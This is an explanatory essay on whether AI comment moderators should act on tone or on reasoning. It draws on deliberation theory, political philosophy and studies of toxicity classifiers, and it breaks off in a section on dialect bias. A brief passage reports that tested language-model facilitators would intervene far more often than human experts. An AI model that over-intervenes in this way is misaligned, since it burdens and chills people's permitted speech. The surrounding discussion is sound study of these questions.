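# Should AI moderators of public debate intervene on tone or on reasoning?

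## How does moderating tone differ from moderating reasoning?

An AI moderator is a program that reads the comments in a public discussion and acts on them. News sites and social media platforms have used automatic filters for years, mostly to catch comments that break their rules. Moderators built on large language models can do more because they can follow a thread and write in it. They can delete an insult, but they can also suggest calmer wording, ask a writer for a reason, or point out that nobody has answered an opponent's argument.

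Whoever sets up an AI moderator has to decide whether it should react to tone or to reasoning. Tone is how people speak to and about each other, and reasoning is whether they support what they say and answer what others have said. The choice matters for legitimacy, meaning whether the people subject to an intervention have good reason to accept it. It also matters for honest disagreement, in which people state their actual views as strongly as they hold them.

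An invented example can help distinguish tone from reasoning. A town council proposes charging drivers five pounds to enter the town centre at any hour, and opens a page for comments. A supporter first argues that the charge would reduce traffic outside the primary school, and then opponents begin to comment.

### Rudeness, intolerance, reasons and replies

Incivility is rude or disrespectful expression, such as insults, mockery and profanity, regardless of the view behind it. "Scrap the charge, you clowns" is uncivil. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini suggests testing whether removing the offending words would make a comment civil without changing its substance. Automatic systems often look for incivility using a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful.

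Intolerance is speech that threatens people or denies them equal standing, and it can be courteous. "I would gently suggest that tenants on benefits sit this consultation out" contains no word that a moderator could delete to make it acceptable. Rossini's two coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from February to July 2015, on Facebook and on news sites. They marked 37.8 percent as uncivil and 7.8 percent as intolerant. Almost half of the intolerant comments (48 percent) were civil, so a filter for rudeness would have missed them. *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, a later experimental study in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US, varies the type of intolerance in a post separately from whether its tone is civil.

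Reasoning includes both justification and reciprocity. Justification means giving a reason for a position and linking the two. Reciprocity means answering other people's arguments rather than only restating one's own. A resident can give an excellent reason against the charge while ignoring what the supporter said about the school. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) therefore scores reciprocity separately, giving a turn 1 if it responds to a specific earlier point and 0 if it does not. In *AI and Deliberation*, Friess, Weinmann and Warné sorted 171 articles on AI in online discussion and found that most aimed at civility or rationality, with less work on reciprocity and equality.

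Moderation means enforcing rules on what people may post, by removal, hiding, warning or sanction. Facilitation means steering a discussion with questions, summaries or invitations, without removing anything. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) attributes the split partly to computer scientists writing mostly about moderation and social scientists about facilitation. It also notes that some use the words interchangeably and that many human moderators do both.

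### Two moderators and four comments

Suppose the council tries two programs on the same page. The tone moderator checks only for incivility, and the reasoning moderator checks only for a justification. Four opponents of the charge have written in.

| Comment | Tone moderator | Reasoning moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, with a reason: "Scrap the charge, you clowns. The first bus gets in at half past seven and the hospital's early shift starts at seven, so the cleaners have to drive, and you'd make them pay to get to work." | Acts, because of "you clowns" | Leaves it alone |
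| Rude, without a reason: "Scrap the charge, you clowns." | Acts, because of "you clowns" | Acts, because there is no reason |
| Polite, with a reason: "Please scrap the charge. The first bus gets in at half past seven and the hospital's early shift starts at seven, so the cleaners have to drive, and you'd make them pay to get to work." | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Polite, without a reason: "Please scrap the charge. With great respect to the council, I hope it will think again." | Leaves it alone | Acts, because there is no reason |

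The programs treat both the rude comment with a reason and the polite comment without one differently, because one program checks only tone and the other only reasoning. If the tone moderator deletes the rude comment, it removes the bus timetable along with the insult, and the council may never hear about the cleaners. If the reasoning moderator lets the comment stand, the councillors have to put up with being called clowns. The tone moderator leaves the polite comment alone, even though the comment gives the council no reason to consider. The reasoning moderator intervenes, which bothers a resident who may only have wanted to register an opinion.

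Rude comments that give reasons are common enough to matter. In Rossini's Brazilian sample, the odds of either incivility or justified opinion were about 61 percent higher where the other was present. Incivility was also more likely where people disagreed, though less likely in direct replies. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, used an open-weight language model to label 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. Public speakers mostly wrote civilly and rationally, while other users were rude more often and also engaged more with one another. Because this compares groups of speakers, it does not establish that the rude comments were the ones that replied to others. Still, much of a tone moderator's work on those threads would have involved the people who were talking to each other.

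### How researchers score a contribution

Whether someone gives a reason is a crude measure of reasoning, and deliberation researchers developed a finer one long before AI moderators existed. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) for parliamentary debates. Its standards come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people reach that acceptance by giving and criticising reasons. Coders go through each speech and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. They score seven things: freedom from interruption, the level of justification, its content (whether it appeals to the common good or to a group's interests), three kinds of respect, and willingness to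 look for a compromise.

The level of justification runs from 0 to 3. In the town's dispute the steps would look like this:

- **0, none.** "Scrap the charge."
- **1, inferior.** "Scrap the charge. My neighbour cleans at the hospital." The writer offers a fact but does not connect it to the charge. Support by illustration alone also scores 1.
- **2, qualified.** The comment about the buses and the early shift, which has one complete link from the charge to a bad result.
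- **3, sophisticated.** The same comment with a second complete reason, such as "and the cameras will cost more than the charge brings in, so everyone's council tax goes up."

A speaker can leave a link unstated if the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understands it. The scale measures only how complete an argument is. Coders don't check whether its premises are true, so a complete argument from a false premise still scores a 2. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, a 2009 revision divides the top level in two, so that a speaker can also reach it by examining one reason in depth.

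The DQI scores respect separately toward the groups a policy would help, toward other people's demands, and toward counterarguments. A speaker scores 0 for ignoring a counterargument, 1 for mentioning it but disparaging it, 2 for mentioning it neutrally, and 3 for explicitly valuing it. All four opponents in the table score 0 because they ignored the point about the school, including the polite one with the good reason. A resident who writes "Your school argument is rubbish, the school isn't even in the zone" scores 1. The DQI therefore ranks a rude answer above a polite failure to answer, while a tone moderator would do the opposite.

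Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left personal politeness out of their coding. They explain that codes of conduct often prescribe it, so it reveals little about genuine respect. The phrase "great respect to the council" in the last comment is an example of such politeness. Tone still affects the coding, because the coders counted sarcasm about a demand as disrespect toward it. "You clowns" would lower the comment's score for respect but not change the 2 for justification.

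The DQI is still the usual measure. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, call it the de facto standard, and had several language models apply a version of it to 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts it to online group chat by scoring engagement instead of the interruptions scored in parliamentary debate. But the DQI has gaps as a rulebook for a moderator. Coders skip clarifying questions, so a resident who asks which streets the zone covers gets no score for a useful contribution. There is no fixed way to combine the seven scores into one. Researchers have also set no threshold for what counts as good enough, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, because the index only compares one debate with another. A council that wanted to enforce a standard of reasoning would have to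 set the threshold itself.

It would also have to live with disputed scores. In the first test, on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues, two coders agreed on 91.5 percent of all their judgements but on only 73.2 percent of those about the level of justification, the lowest figure for any category. (How well AI systems do at this is a question in its own right.)

### Stories and anger

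Some theorists objected to the measure itself. Suppose a fifth opponent writes: "I clean at the hospital. All last winter I walked in at six in the dark because there is no bus, and when I read about this charge I sat down and cried." A strict coder might well give her a 1 because she offers an illustration without a stated link. Yet she has told the council something it needs to know, and the comment about shift times arguably makes the same point without the personal details.

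In *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues gave the two sides of this argument their usual names, Type I and Type II deliberation. Type I is the Habermasian kind, which the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) measures. People justify their positions at length, mean what they say and yield to the better argument. Type II also admits storytelling, rhetoric and emotion. It draws on an objection from the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young that dispassionate argument is a style that suits the privileged, so a forum that counts only this style shuts out many disadvantaged people. Young added that a controlled and measured manner can itself manipulate, because it commands authority.

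Type II is hard to limit. At its widest it covers every way in which people in conflict try to influence one another, and Bächtiger and colleagues warn that so broad a definition lets manipulation and coercion back in. It would also leave a reasoning moderator with hardly anything to act on. They propose dividing a debate into stages. Stories and anger may open up a question, and the debate as a whole may count as good enough if at least one stage contains an exchange of reasons. In the town's debate, a moderator could leave the cleaner's story alone and start asking for reasons when the council begins choosing between versions of the charge. Frey and colleagues built their classifier to detect storytelling and emotion as well as rationality and civility, so a present-day program need not be limited to the narrow definition.

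### From removal to summary

Each program could act in at least seven ways. The table below lists them from most to least coercive, in the form each usually takes.

| Form | Aimed at tone | Aimed at reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes comments that contain insults | Deletes comments that contain no reason |
| Hiding | Folds insulting comments behind a warning | Folds unsupported comments at the foot of the page |
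| Pre-posting prompt | "Others may find this insulting. Post it anyway?" | "You haven't said why. Post it anyway?" |
| Rewording | Offers the same comment without "you clowns" | Offers a draft that spells out why the shift times matter |
| Question | "How would you put this to a councillor in person?" | "What would the charge change for you?" |
| Supplied counterargument | Replies that the councillors are volunteers trying to fix a real problem | Replies with the point about traffic outside the school |
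| Summary | Restates an angry thread in neutral words | Lists the arguments on each side and marks those still unanswered |

*SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation on social media, classifies removal as "hard" moderation, and warning labels and quarantine as "soft" moderation. A quarantined comment stays up behind a warning page, and readers have to choose to open it.

A pre-posting prompt is a message that asks the writer to reconsider a draft before anyone else has seen it. *Key to Kindness* (2024) examines such prompts inside a phone's keyboard, and *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) describes a tool that shows people the toxicity score of what they are typing.

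In rewording, an AI writes an alternative version of a comment that is meant to keep its point and change its manner. This suits tone well. In the table of four comments, the polite comment with a reason is a reworded version of the rude comment with a reason. Rewording the rude comment without a reason would produce something like "Please scrap the charge", which contains no more argument than the original. To improve the reasoning, the AI has to write out a link that the commenter left unstated, and it may then supply a reason that the commenter never had.

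The question in the reasoning column is a Socratic prompt, an open question that asks a writer to explain or examine a position without supplying an answer. A counterargument, by contrast, gives people content. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) had a large language model write a counterargument for each participant, tailored to the position the person had just stated.

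### Target and force

Every row of that table has an entry in both columns. What a moderator reacts to is a separate choice from how forcefully it intervenes, which depends largely on whether the writer can decline. A comment box that won't accept a post until the writer has filled in a field headed "because" blocks people as surely as deletion does, even though it nominally only asks a question. It may also produce a chilling effect, in which people withhold permitted speech because they expect a sanction, a correction or extra effort. A prompt about insults that the writer can dismiss with one tap is far gentler, although it concerns tone.

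In practice, what moderators target tends to go with how they intervene. Platforms police tone by flagging and removing content, while people who care about reasoning tend to be facilitators, who ask questions. Human moderators often move from friendly reminders to threats and then to discipline, a sequence Korre and colleagues call an escalation ladder. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked experts in computational social science where they would step into a discussion as facilitators. Even these experts kept falling back on content moderation in the pilot rounds, and the researchers had to train them to tell it apart from facilitation.

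A comparison of tone moderation and reasoning moderation can easily mislead if the two programs also differ in force. Suppose the town runs one program that deletes insulting comments and another that politely asks, once, for a reason, and residents find the second fairer. The council still does not know whether they object to having their manners policed or to having their words deleted. It could find out by comparing a dismissible prompt about insults with a dismissible prompt about missing reasons. To learn about force as well, it would need to add a compulsory version of each, making four groups of residents. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues used a similar design to study the arguments that people read. Across 3,303 participants in the US and the UK, they randomly varied whether the model's counterargument was respectful and, independently, whether it rested on evidence or on emotion.

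Moderation also becomes more forceful when it is more frequent. The six open-source language models that Tsirmpas and colleagues tested would have intervened much more often than the human experts did. Residents who get the same optional question under every comment they write may soon stop seeing it as optional.

Moderators can also target qualities other than tone and reasoning. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat civility as a minimum requirement and prompt people toward intellectual humility, the recognition of one's own intellectual limits, which they describe as "orthogonal to tone and sentiment". An opponent of the charge could show this humility while angry, for example by saying, "I don't know what the traffic figures are, but this is a rotten way to treat the cleaners."

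## What would make either kind of intervention legitimate?

Suppose the council's program deletes the comment that calls the charge "a rotten way to treat the cleaners", and the writer asks what gives the council the right. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy by counting how many people in her place accept the answer. Whether she has good reason to accept it is a question for political philosophers, who were debating rude speech and bad arguments long before moderation could be automated. They mostly had laws, parliaments and public meetings in mind, so their conclusions need some adapting to fit a comment page.

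### Whom a ban on harsh language would burden

At the end of *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) considers the view that any opinion should be allowed if it is expressed temperately. He doubts that anyone can say where temperate discussion stops. If the test is whether the people under attack take offence, he argues, they will take offence whenever the attack is strong, and they will consider an opponent intemperate if he presses them hard and shows any feeling. A toxicity score is close to that test, since it estimates how readers will react to a comment. Residents who like the charge might find the comment about the hospital's early shift more annoying than one with no substance, because they can't answer it.

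Mill also thought people wanted to ban invective and sarcasm only when they were aimed at the prevailing opinion. Anyone who used them against dissenters could expect praise for "honest zeal and righteous indignation". Dissenters already had to speak very carefully to get a hearing, while abuse from the majority deterred people from stating unpopular views and from listening to them. If society had to restrain one side, he thought it should be the majority. For example, he saw more need to discourage attacks on unbelief than attacks on religion.

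Mill's point about burdens is a weaker argument against tone rules than it first appears. He would have had more sympathy for a ban that applied equally to both sides, and an AI moderator can at least attempt one. If dissenters already mind their language, an even-handed ban would mostly restrain the majority and reduce the abuse that keeps dissenters quiet. A ban that fell mainly on dissenters would make their position worse. By Mill's reasoning, then, a tone rule's fairness depends on how evenly the moderator enforces it, which researchers can measure.

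Mill would probably still have objected to the council deleting insults. He held that law and authority have "no business" restraining either side, and he left that to public opinion, which should judge each case on its circumstances. A council that removes comments from its own consultation is acting as an authority. A program that answers the clown comment with a mild rebuke is closer to what Mill had in mind, although residents may take the rebuke as coming from the council.

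Mill considered bad reasoning a worse offence than bad manners. He thought the worst things a debater can do are to argue sophistically, suppress facts, or misrepresent the opposing view. But people constantly do all of this in good faith, so an observer can rarely show that anyone is to blame. This is a reason not to punish people for how they reason. To sanction a resident for distorting the argument about the school, a moderator would have to know that she hadn't simply misunderstood it. The moderator could ask her "What do you think the supporter was saying about the school?" without knowing whether she had distorted the argument or misunderstood it.

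Mill also gives a reason in favor of asking. He argues that when nobody contests an opinion, most people come to hold it as a prejudice, with little sense of the grounds for it. He expected the clash of opinions to help calm bystanders most and impassioned partisans least. A prompt that fails to move the person who receives it might still help the people reading along, so anyone testing a moderator should probably look at its effect on them too.

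### Who owes reasons to whom

A moderator that asks for reasons can appeal to a more recent tradition, deliberative democracy, which holds that citizens and officials should justify binding decisions to one another. Its main source is Jürgen Habermas, and the Discourse Quality Index draws on his standards. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (2004) explain that for Habermas a decision gets its legitimacy from the people's collective judgement, which has to emerge from a disciplined exchange of reasons rather than a count of what people want.

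Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, points out that deliberative theorists treat arbitrary power as the opposite of reason, rather than emotion, as in everyday speech. A decision fails their standard if powerful interests push it through, however calmly they do it. On this reading, anger alone doesn't make a comment unreasonable, so a tone moderator doesn't defend reason merely by removing anger. But a reasoning moderator is itself an arbitrary power if it deletes comments without saying why.

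Gutmann and Thompson ground the duty to give reasons in respect. People who impose rules on one another should treat each other as agents who take part in governing, by offering reasons that the others can understand and that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Gutmann and Thompson call this reciprocity. It is broader than answering an opponent's argument but includes it, because leaders should respond to the reasons that citizens give back. They also want decisions to remain open to challenge, because people make mistakes and those who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they may be able to reverse it later.

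Their best example comes from Oregon in the early 1990s. A state commission had to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings that asked people to speak as members of a statewide community, and it revised the list over several rounds. Most observers thought the new list was better, and when legislators saw what they would have to cut, they found more money. The process still had a serious flaw. Asking for reasons improved the discussion among the people who came, but the poor citizens whom the rationing would affect were largely absent.

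The Oregon case supports inviting reasons much more than it supports compelling them. Gutmann and Thompson accept that not every issue needs deliberation all the time, and that in elections citizens express their will without explaining it. "Please scrap the charge" resembles a vote. Their rivals, who hold an aggregative view of democracy, would call it a complete contribution, because they think a government's job is to combine preferences fairly, whatever lies behind them. Gutmann and Thompson concede that this view is less paternalistic, but object that it takes existing preferences and the distribution of power behind them as given, and offers no process for changing anyone's mind. A council could accommodate both views by asking for reasons while making clear that the objection counts with or without them.

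### Rawls's duty of civility

John Rawls's "duty of civility" concerns the reasons people give for their political positions, not their manners, so it does not justify moderating tone. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) defines it as a duty to explain one's position on fundamental political questions through a political conception of justice, using values that other free and equal citizens might reasonably endorse. A government minister who swears while appealing to equal liberty arguably meets this duty, while one who courteously defends a law by citing scripture alone does not.

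Rawls's idea of public reason doesn't give a reasoning moderator much of a warrant either. He applies it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and only when constitutional essentials or matters of basic justice are at stake. He excludes civil society and media of any kind. Ordinary citizens meet the duty of public reason mainly by holding officials to it. For Rawls this duty is moral and not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. The councillors, as officials, come closest to owing the town this kind of justification, although a driving charge is hardly a constitutional matter. The duty applies to the residents in the comment box almost not at all.

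Even among officials, the duty is in tension with honest disagreement. Thompson, in *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons*, remarks that deliberately leaving out relevant reasons looks more like a vice than a virtue. Suppose a resident opposes the charge because she believes nobody should have to pay to reach Sunday worship. If a moderator nudged her toward reasons everyone could share, she might write a smoother comment about local shops, and the council would then answer an argument she doesn't hold. Rawls allows religious arguments in political discussion, provided that someone in due course supplies public reasons as well. A moderator that follows him should therefore let her say what she thinks, and at most ask whether there is also a reason that would appeal to people who don't go to church.

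Rawls's standard is more useful when the council applies it to itself. He holds that officials exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might also accept them. It is not enough for people to understand the reasons. Rawls notes that Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. Moderation is far milder, but a writer whose comment is removed under "rule 4" may also understand what happened and still have no reason to accept the rule.

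### Respect and the case for tone rules

The strongest case for acting on tone starts from equality. Even if anyone may join a debate, it is not open on equal terms when some people have to put up with abuse to take part. Mill himself makes part of this argument when he says that abuse from the majority silences dissenters. How often hostility drives people out is an empirical question, but the principle applies even if the number is small. Gutmann (2007), in *The lure & dangers of extremist rhetoric*, argues that such rhetoric also harms the debate as a whole. She welcomes robust controversy, but says extremist rhetoric stops citizens and officials from engaging with each other on substance, and so blocks compromises that would leave every side better off than the status quo.

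Iris Marion Young, better known as a critic of polite deliberation, also offers some support. According to *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers 2007), Young thought that participants should explicitly acknowledge the people they want to persuade, and she devoted a section of *Inclusion and Democracy* to greeting. A resident who opens with "you clowns" falls short of that standard.

These arguments don't all support the same rule. The argument about equal standing applies most strongly to intolerance, such as the courteous suggestion about tenants on benefits, which a tone moderator would miss. It also applies to sustained personal attacks, but only weakly to swearing at a policy or to a single insult aimed at elected councillors, who have far more power over the outcome than the person insulting them. Gutmann's argument covers more incivility, but it depends on the prediction that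 people will engage with the substance once the rhetoric cools. They may, but deleting a comment doesn't by itself make anyone respond to its substance.

The political theorist Teresa Bejan thinks even well-meant standards of respect ask too much. Introducing her book in The Immanent Frame's *Mere Civility* (2017), she goes back to seventeenth-century arguments about religious toleration, in which people worried about what they called "persecution of the tongue". Maryland's Toleration Act of 1649 resembled a modern banned-word list, with seventeen offensive names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest", and a catch-all for any other reproachful term about religion. Bejan reports that Catholics and Quakers soon found the authorities' prosecution of incivility hard to distinguish from persecution.

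Bejan compares three seventeenth-century models of civility. Thomas Hobbes wanted the sovereign to regulate speech closely, to spare citizens the unpleasantness of disagreement. John Locke wanted disagreement to be sincere, respectful and always "reasonable", and he therefore excluded Catholics, atheists and the intolerant from toleration. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, asked only for what Bejan calls mere civility. People could hold one another in contempt, and say so, as long as they tolerated each other and each other's rudeness. Locke's model is the closest to an AI moderator that polices both tone and reasoning, and Bejan's history suggests that such a moderator might go wrong because whoever defines "reasonable" also decides who may speak. She extends the criticism to Rawls, whose duty of civility she sees as part of political theorists' habit of reducing civility to respect.

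Bejan credits Williams with the most tolerant society of his century. That shows such a society was possible, but one small colony isn't enough evidence that mere civility made it work. Her minimum also gives the council little ground for acting against the comment about tenants, because Williams tolerated the intolerant. And a standard that allows people to live alongside opponents they despise may not be enough for residents who have to settle on a policy by the end of the month. Bejan doesn't want to abolish standards of conduct. She says that every society has them, and that the task is to work out which are irredeemably suppressive and which are indispensable.

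### Whose reasons count as good ones

"Against Deliberation" (Sanders, 1997) gives grounds for doubting that a council could escape these difficulties by ignoring tone and asking only for reasons. Sanders's main objection is that supporters of deliberation cannot guarantee everyone an equal opportunity to take part. She proposes an alternative model, testimony, in which people tell others their own perspective. Unlike deliberation as she understands it, testimony would not exclude a position because someone expressed it immoderately or emotionally.

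Sanders based her case partly on jury research, since a jury gives ordinary people equal votes and asks them to reason together. Mid-twentieth-century studies found that upper-class men talked more than women and lower-class jurors. *Representation through Participation* re-examined the question with data from 2,189 jurors on 302 criminal juries in four places. Social status still shaped who took part, but the patterns for race and gender differed in some surprising ways from the older findings. Sanders's general worry therefore holds up better than any fixed list of which groups speak less, and a council shouldn't assume it knows which residents a rule will burden.

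Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but gives what they say less weight because of unstated expectations about proper speech. Young also objected that a measured manner can disguise self-interest and that demands for neutrality count against the less powerful. As Chambers explains, Young argued that rhetoric can improve a discussion because someone who tries to move a particular audience has to attend to what that audience needs.

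This objection applies to both of the council's programs, though less visibly to the reasoning moderator. A resident who went to university can fill in the compulsory "because" field in three seconds with "because it's regressive", having learned long ago what a reason should look like. The cleaner who walks to work in the dark has a much better reason, but she may not recognise her story as one, and she closes the page. The field would have measured how familiar residents are with a form of words. A rule against insults at least requires something that most people know how to do.

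In a passage that Chambers quotes, Young asks participants to hear out any way of speaking, provided that the speaker is trying to cooperate and to solve a shared problem. A moderator could use that condition to decide when to intervene, but it would have to judge people's aims, which Mill considered nearly impossible.

### What the defenders say

Neblo replies that critics have the theory wrong. Habermas argued that feelings supply data for moral justification, much as sense perception does for science. Neblo describes twelve roles for emotion in deliberation, from noticing that a situation matters to protesting when deliberation shuts people out. The activist group ACT UP used direct action in the 1980s to force attention onto the growing AIDS epidemic, which American policymakers had largely ignored. A tone rule that removed such anger would have removed a sign that the official discussion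 was missing something.

Hall (2007) similarly argues that deliberation already involves passion, and that the habit of opposing reason to passion helps keep inequalities of gender, race and class in place. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends deliberation more combatively, answering the challenges Young raised on behalf of political activists and challenging activism in return. Chambers, herself a deliberative theorist, grants that Young found a blind spot.

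Neblo's reply answers the objection to the theory, but a moderator applies a scoring rule, and the objection still holds if that rule requires an explicit link between a fact and a demand. Neblo offers a way round this from a citizens' panel in Oregon on mandatory minimum sentences for repeat drunk drivers. One participant described being hit by an impaired driver and what followed. The other panellists then worked to turn this story and others like it into reasons for and against the proposal, so the teller didn't have to make the argument alone. A facilitator on the council's page could likewise ask everyone what the cleaner's story implies for the hours of the charge, instead of asking her to justify it.

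He also describes a common experience that should worry anyone who wants to require reasons. Someone better informed argues a person into a hasty conclusion. The person feels that it is wrong, but works out only later why they were right to resist. People can have good grounds that they can't yet state. A moderator that treats their silence as a failure will push them to agree too soon or to invent a reason.

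No rule for a comment page will fully answer the critics. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* traces part of the problem to mass communication, where biases toward advantaged groups shape the shared ideas that people bring to a discussion, so even very favourable rules of deliberation leave inequality in place. The council can't fix that inequality, but it can avoid adding to it.

### Four tests

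The arguments conflict on many points, but a council can draw four requirements from them. All four apply to interventions on both tone and reasoning, and the more forcefully a program intervenes, the more strictly it should have to meet them.

1. **The rule treats all viewpoints alike.** This comes from Mill. To check it, a researcher could take "Scrap the charge, you clowns", change it to "Keep the charge, you clowns", and see whether the moderator responds the same way. For reasoning, the researcher would swap the conclusions of equally complete arguments. Unequal totals do not prove a failure, because one side may simply be ruder or give fewer reasons. The moderator fails if it treats equivalent comments differently.

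2. **The speaker keeps control of the meaning.** Thompson's worry about withheld reasons points this way, and so does Neblo's account of turning feelings into arguments, in which people judge a proposed wording partly by whether it feels right. The speaker is the best judge of that. Rewording is the most exposed form of intervention, since softening "rotten" to "not ideal" changes how strongly the cleaner's defender objects, and a drafted reason may be one that she never had. She should be able to see the change, refuse it and still post. Deletion fails outright, because it leaves her no meaning to control.

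3. **The speaker gets an explanation and can contest it.** Gutmann and Thompson ask for accessible reasons and decisions that remain open to challenge, and Rawls adds that the reasons should be ones the speaker could accept. A writer who sees only a toxicity score of 0.87 has neither an explanation nor anything to argue with. (Some laws already oblige platforms to explain removals.) For a reasoning moderator, an adequate explanation would name the missing link or the unanswered point, and the writer could reply that any reader would understand the link anyway.

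4. **The rule does not raise the cost of speaking more for some groups than for others.** Sanders and Young supply this one, and it covers time, effort and embarrassment as well as deleted comments. Checking it means finding out who rewrites, who gives up and who never starts. A log of posted comments cannot show this, because the people whom the rule deterred are not in it.

The tests for viewpoints and for burdens can conflict. If a demand for reasons silences residents with less schooling, the council might consider exempting them. But if those residents mostly oppose the charge, the exemption would in effect hold one side to a lower standard. Making the request optional for everyone avoids that, and it eases the burden on the people who find giving reasons hardest without the moderator needing to know who they are.

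## Can an AI recognise hostility and weak reasoning?

The four tests assume that the council's program can detect what it should act on. A stock insult such as "you clowns" is easy to detect. Programs do worse when a remark's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. Judging reasons is harder still, partly because people disagree about what makes a reason good.

### How a toxicity score works

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

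To build it, Jigsaw had raters read comments from online forums and mark whether each one was toxic. A comment that six out of ten raters marked as toxic got a label of 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. Jigsaw then trained language models on millions of comments to estimate the label from the text alone. Such a model picks up any pattern that tends to go with high labels, even one unrelated to what the raters objected to.

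The score has no effect until the site chooses a threshold above which it will act. Suppose the council's page receives 1,000 comments, 100 of which contain insults. With a reasonably good classifier, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Insults caught | Insults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 135 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 10 |

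Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 125 false alarms (harmless comments that the program flags) but lets through 50 more insults. No threshold avoids both errors, because some harmless comments score higher than some insults. For example, "This charge is bloody stupid" may well score higher than a sneer with no rude words.

Researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged comments that deserved a flag, and recall, the share of insults that the program caught. At a threshold of 0.7, precision here is 61 percent and recall is 70 percent. The F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, is 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

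Precision also depends on how rude the page is. If only 20 of the 1,000 comments contained insults, the same program at 0.7 would catch 14 of them and raise 49 false alarms. This makes a raw score easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, and hardly any real page is like that. Even if 0.87 meant an 87 percent chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean only about 26 percent on a page where one comment in 20 is toxic. (Odds of 0.87 to 0.13 are about 6.7 to 1. Multiplying by the page's odds of 1 to 19 leaves 0.35 to 1.)

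Perspective did much worse than the invented classifier on some real political speech. Hartmann and colleagues report results from Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with the labels people had given them for incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, Perspective would miss two-thirds of the uncivil tweets, and two-thirds of the tweets it flagged would be civil.

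One reason is that Perspective scores each text by itself, without the conversation around it. It tends to flag comments that quote or answer abuse, and to miss hatred that readers can recognise only from background knowledge. Another reason is that toxicity and incivility are not quite the same. Jigsaw's public definition covers comments that are both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it meets only one of these two conditions.

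### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw cites evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to another system.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they use its closure to argue that researchers should never have depended on a tool they did not control. Jigsaw had retrained the model over the years without version numbers or a full public record of changes, so the same text could get different scores at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. After the closure, nobody will be able to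 check the old scores.

A site that wants to replace Perspective can choose among other classifiers and general language models, but Hartmann and colleagues find faults in each option they consider. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models adapted for screening text, take a written policy as an instruction, so whoever writes the policy has to define what counts as a violation.

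The written policy is a real improvement for the council. The council could specify that residents may insult the charge but not each other, and could give the model the preceding comments. But it would have to record the exact model and policy wording it used. Otherwise it could not explain to a resident in March why the program deleted her comment when a similar one had stayed up in January.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper that argues against Perspective's replacements based on their design and documentation, not on new tests. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

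### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers can mistake dialect for toxicity. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that toxicity labels in widely used datasets correlated with markers of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

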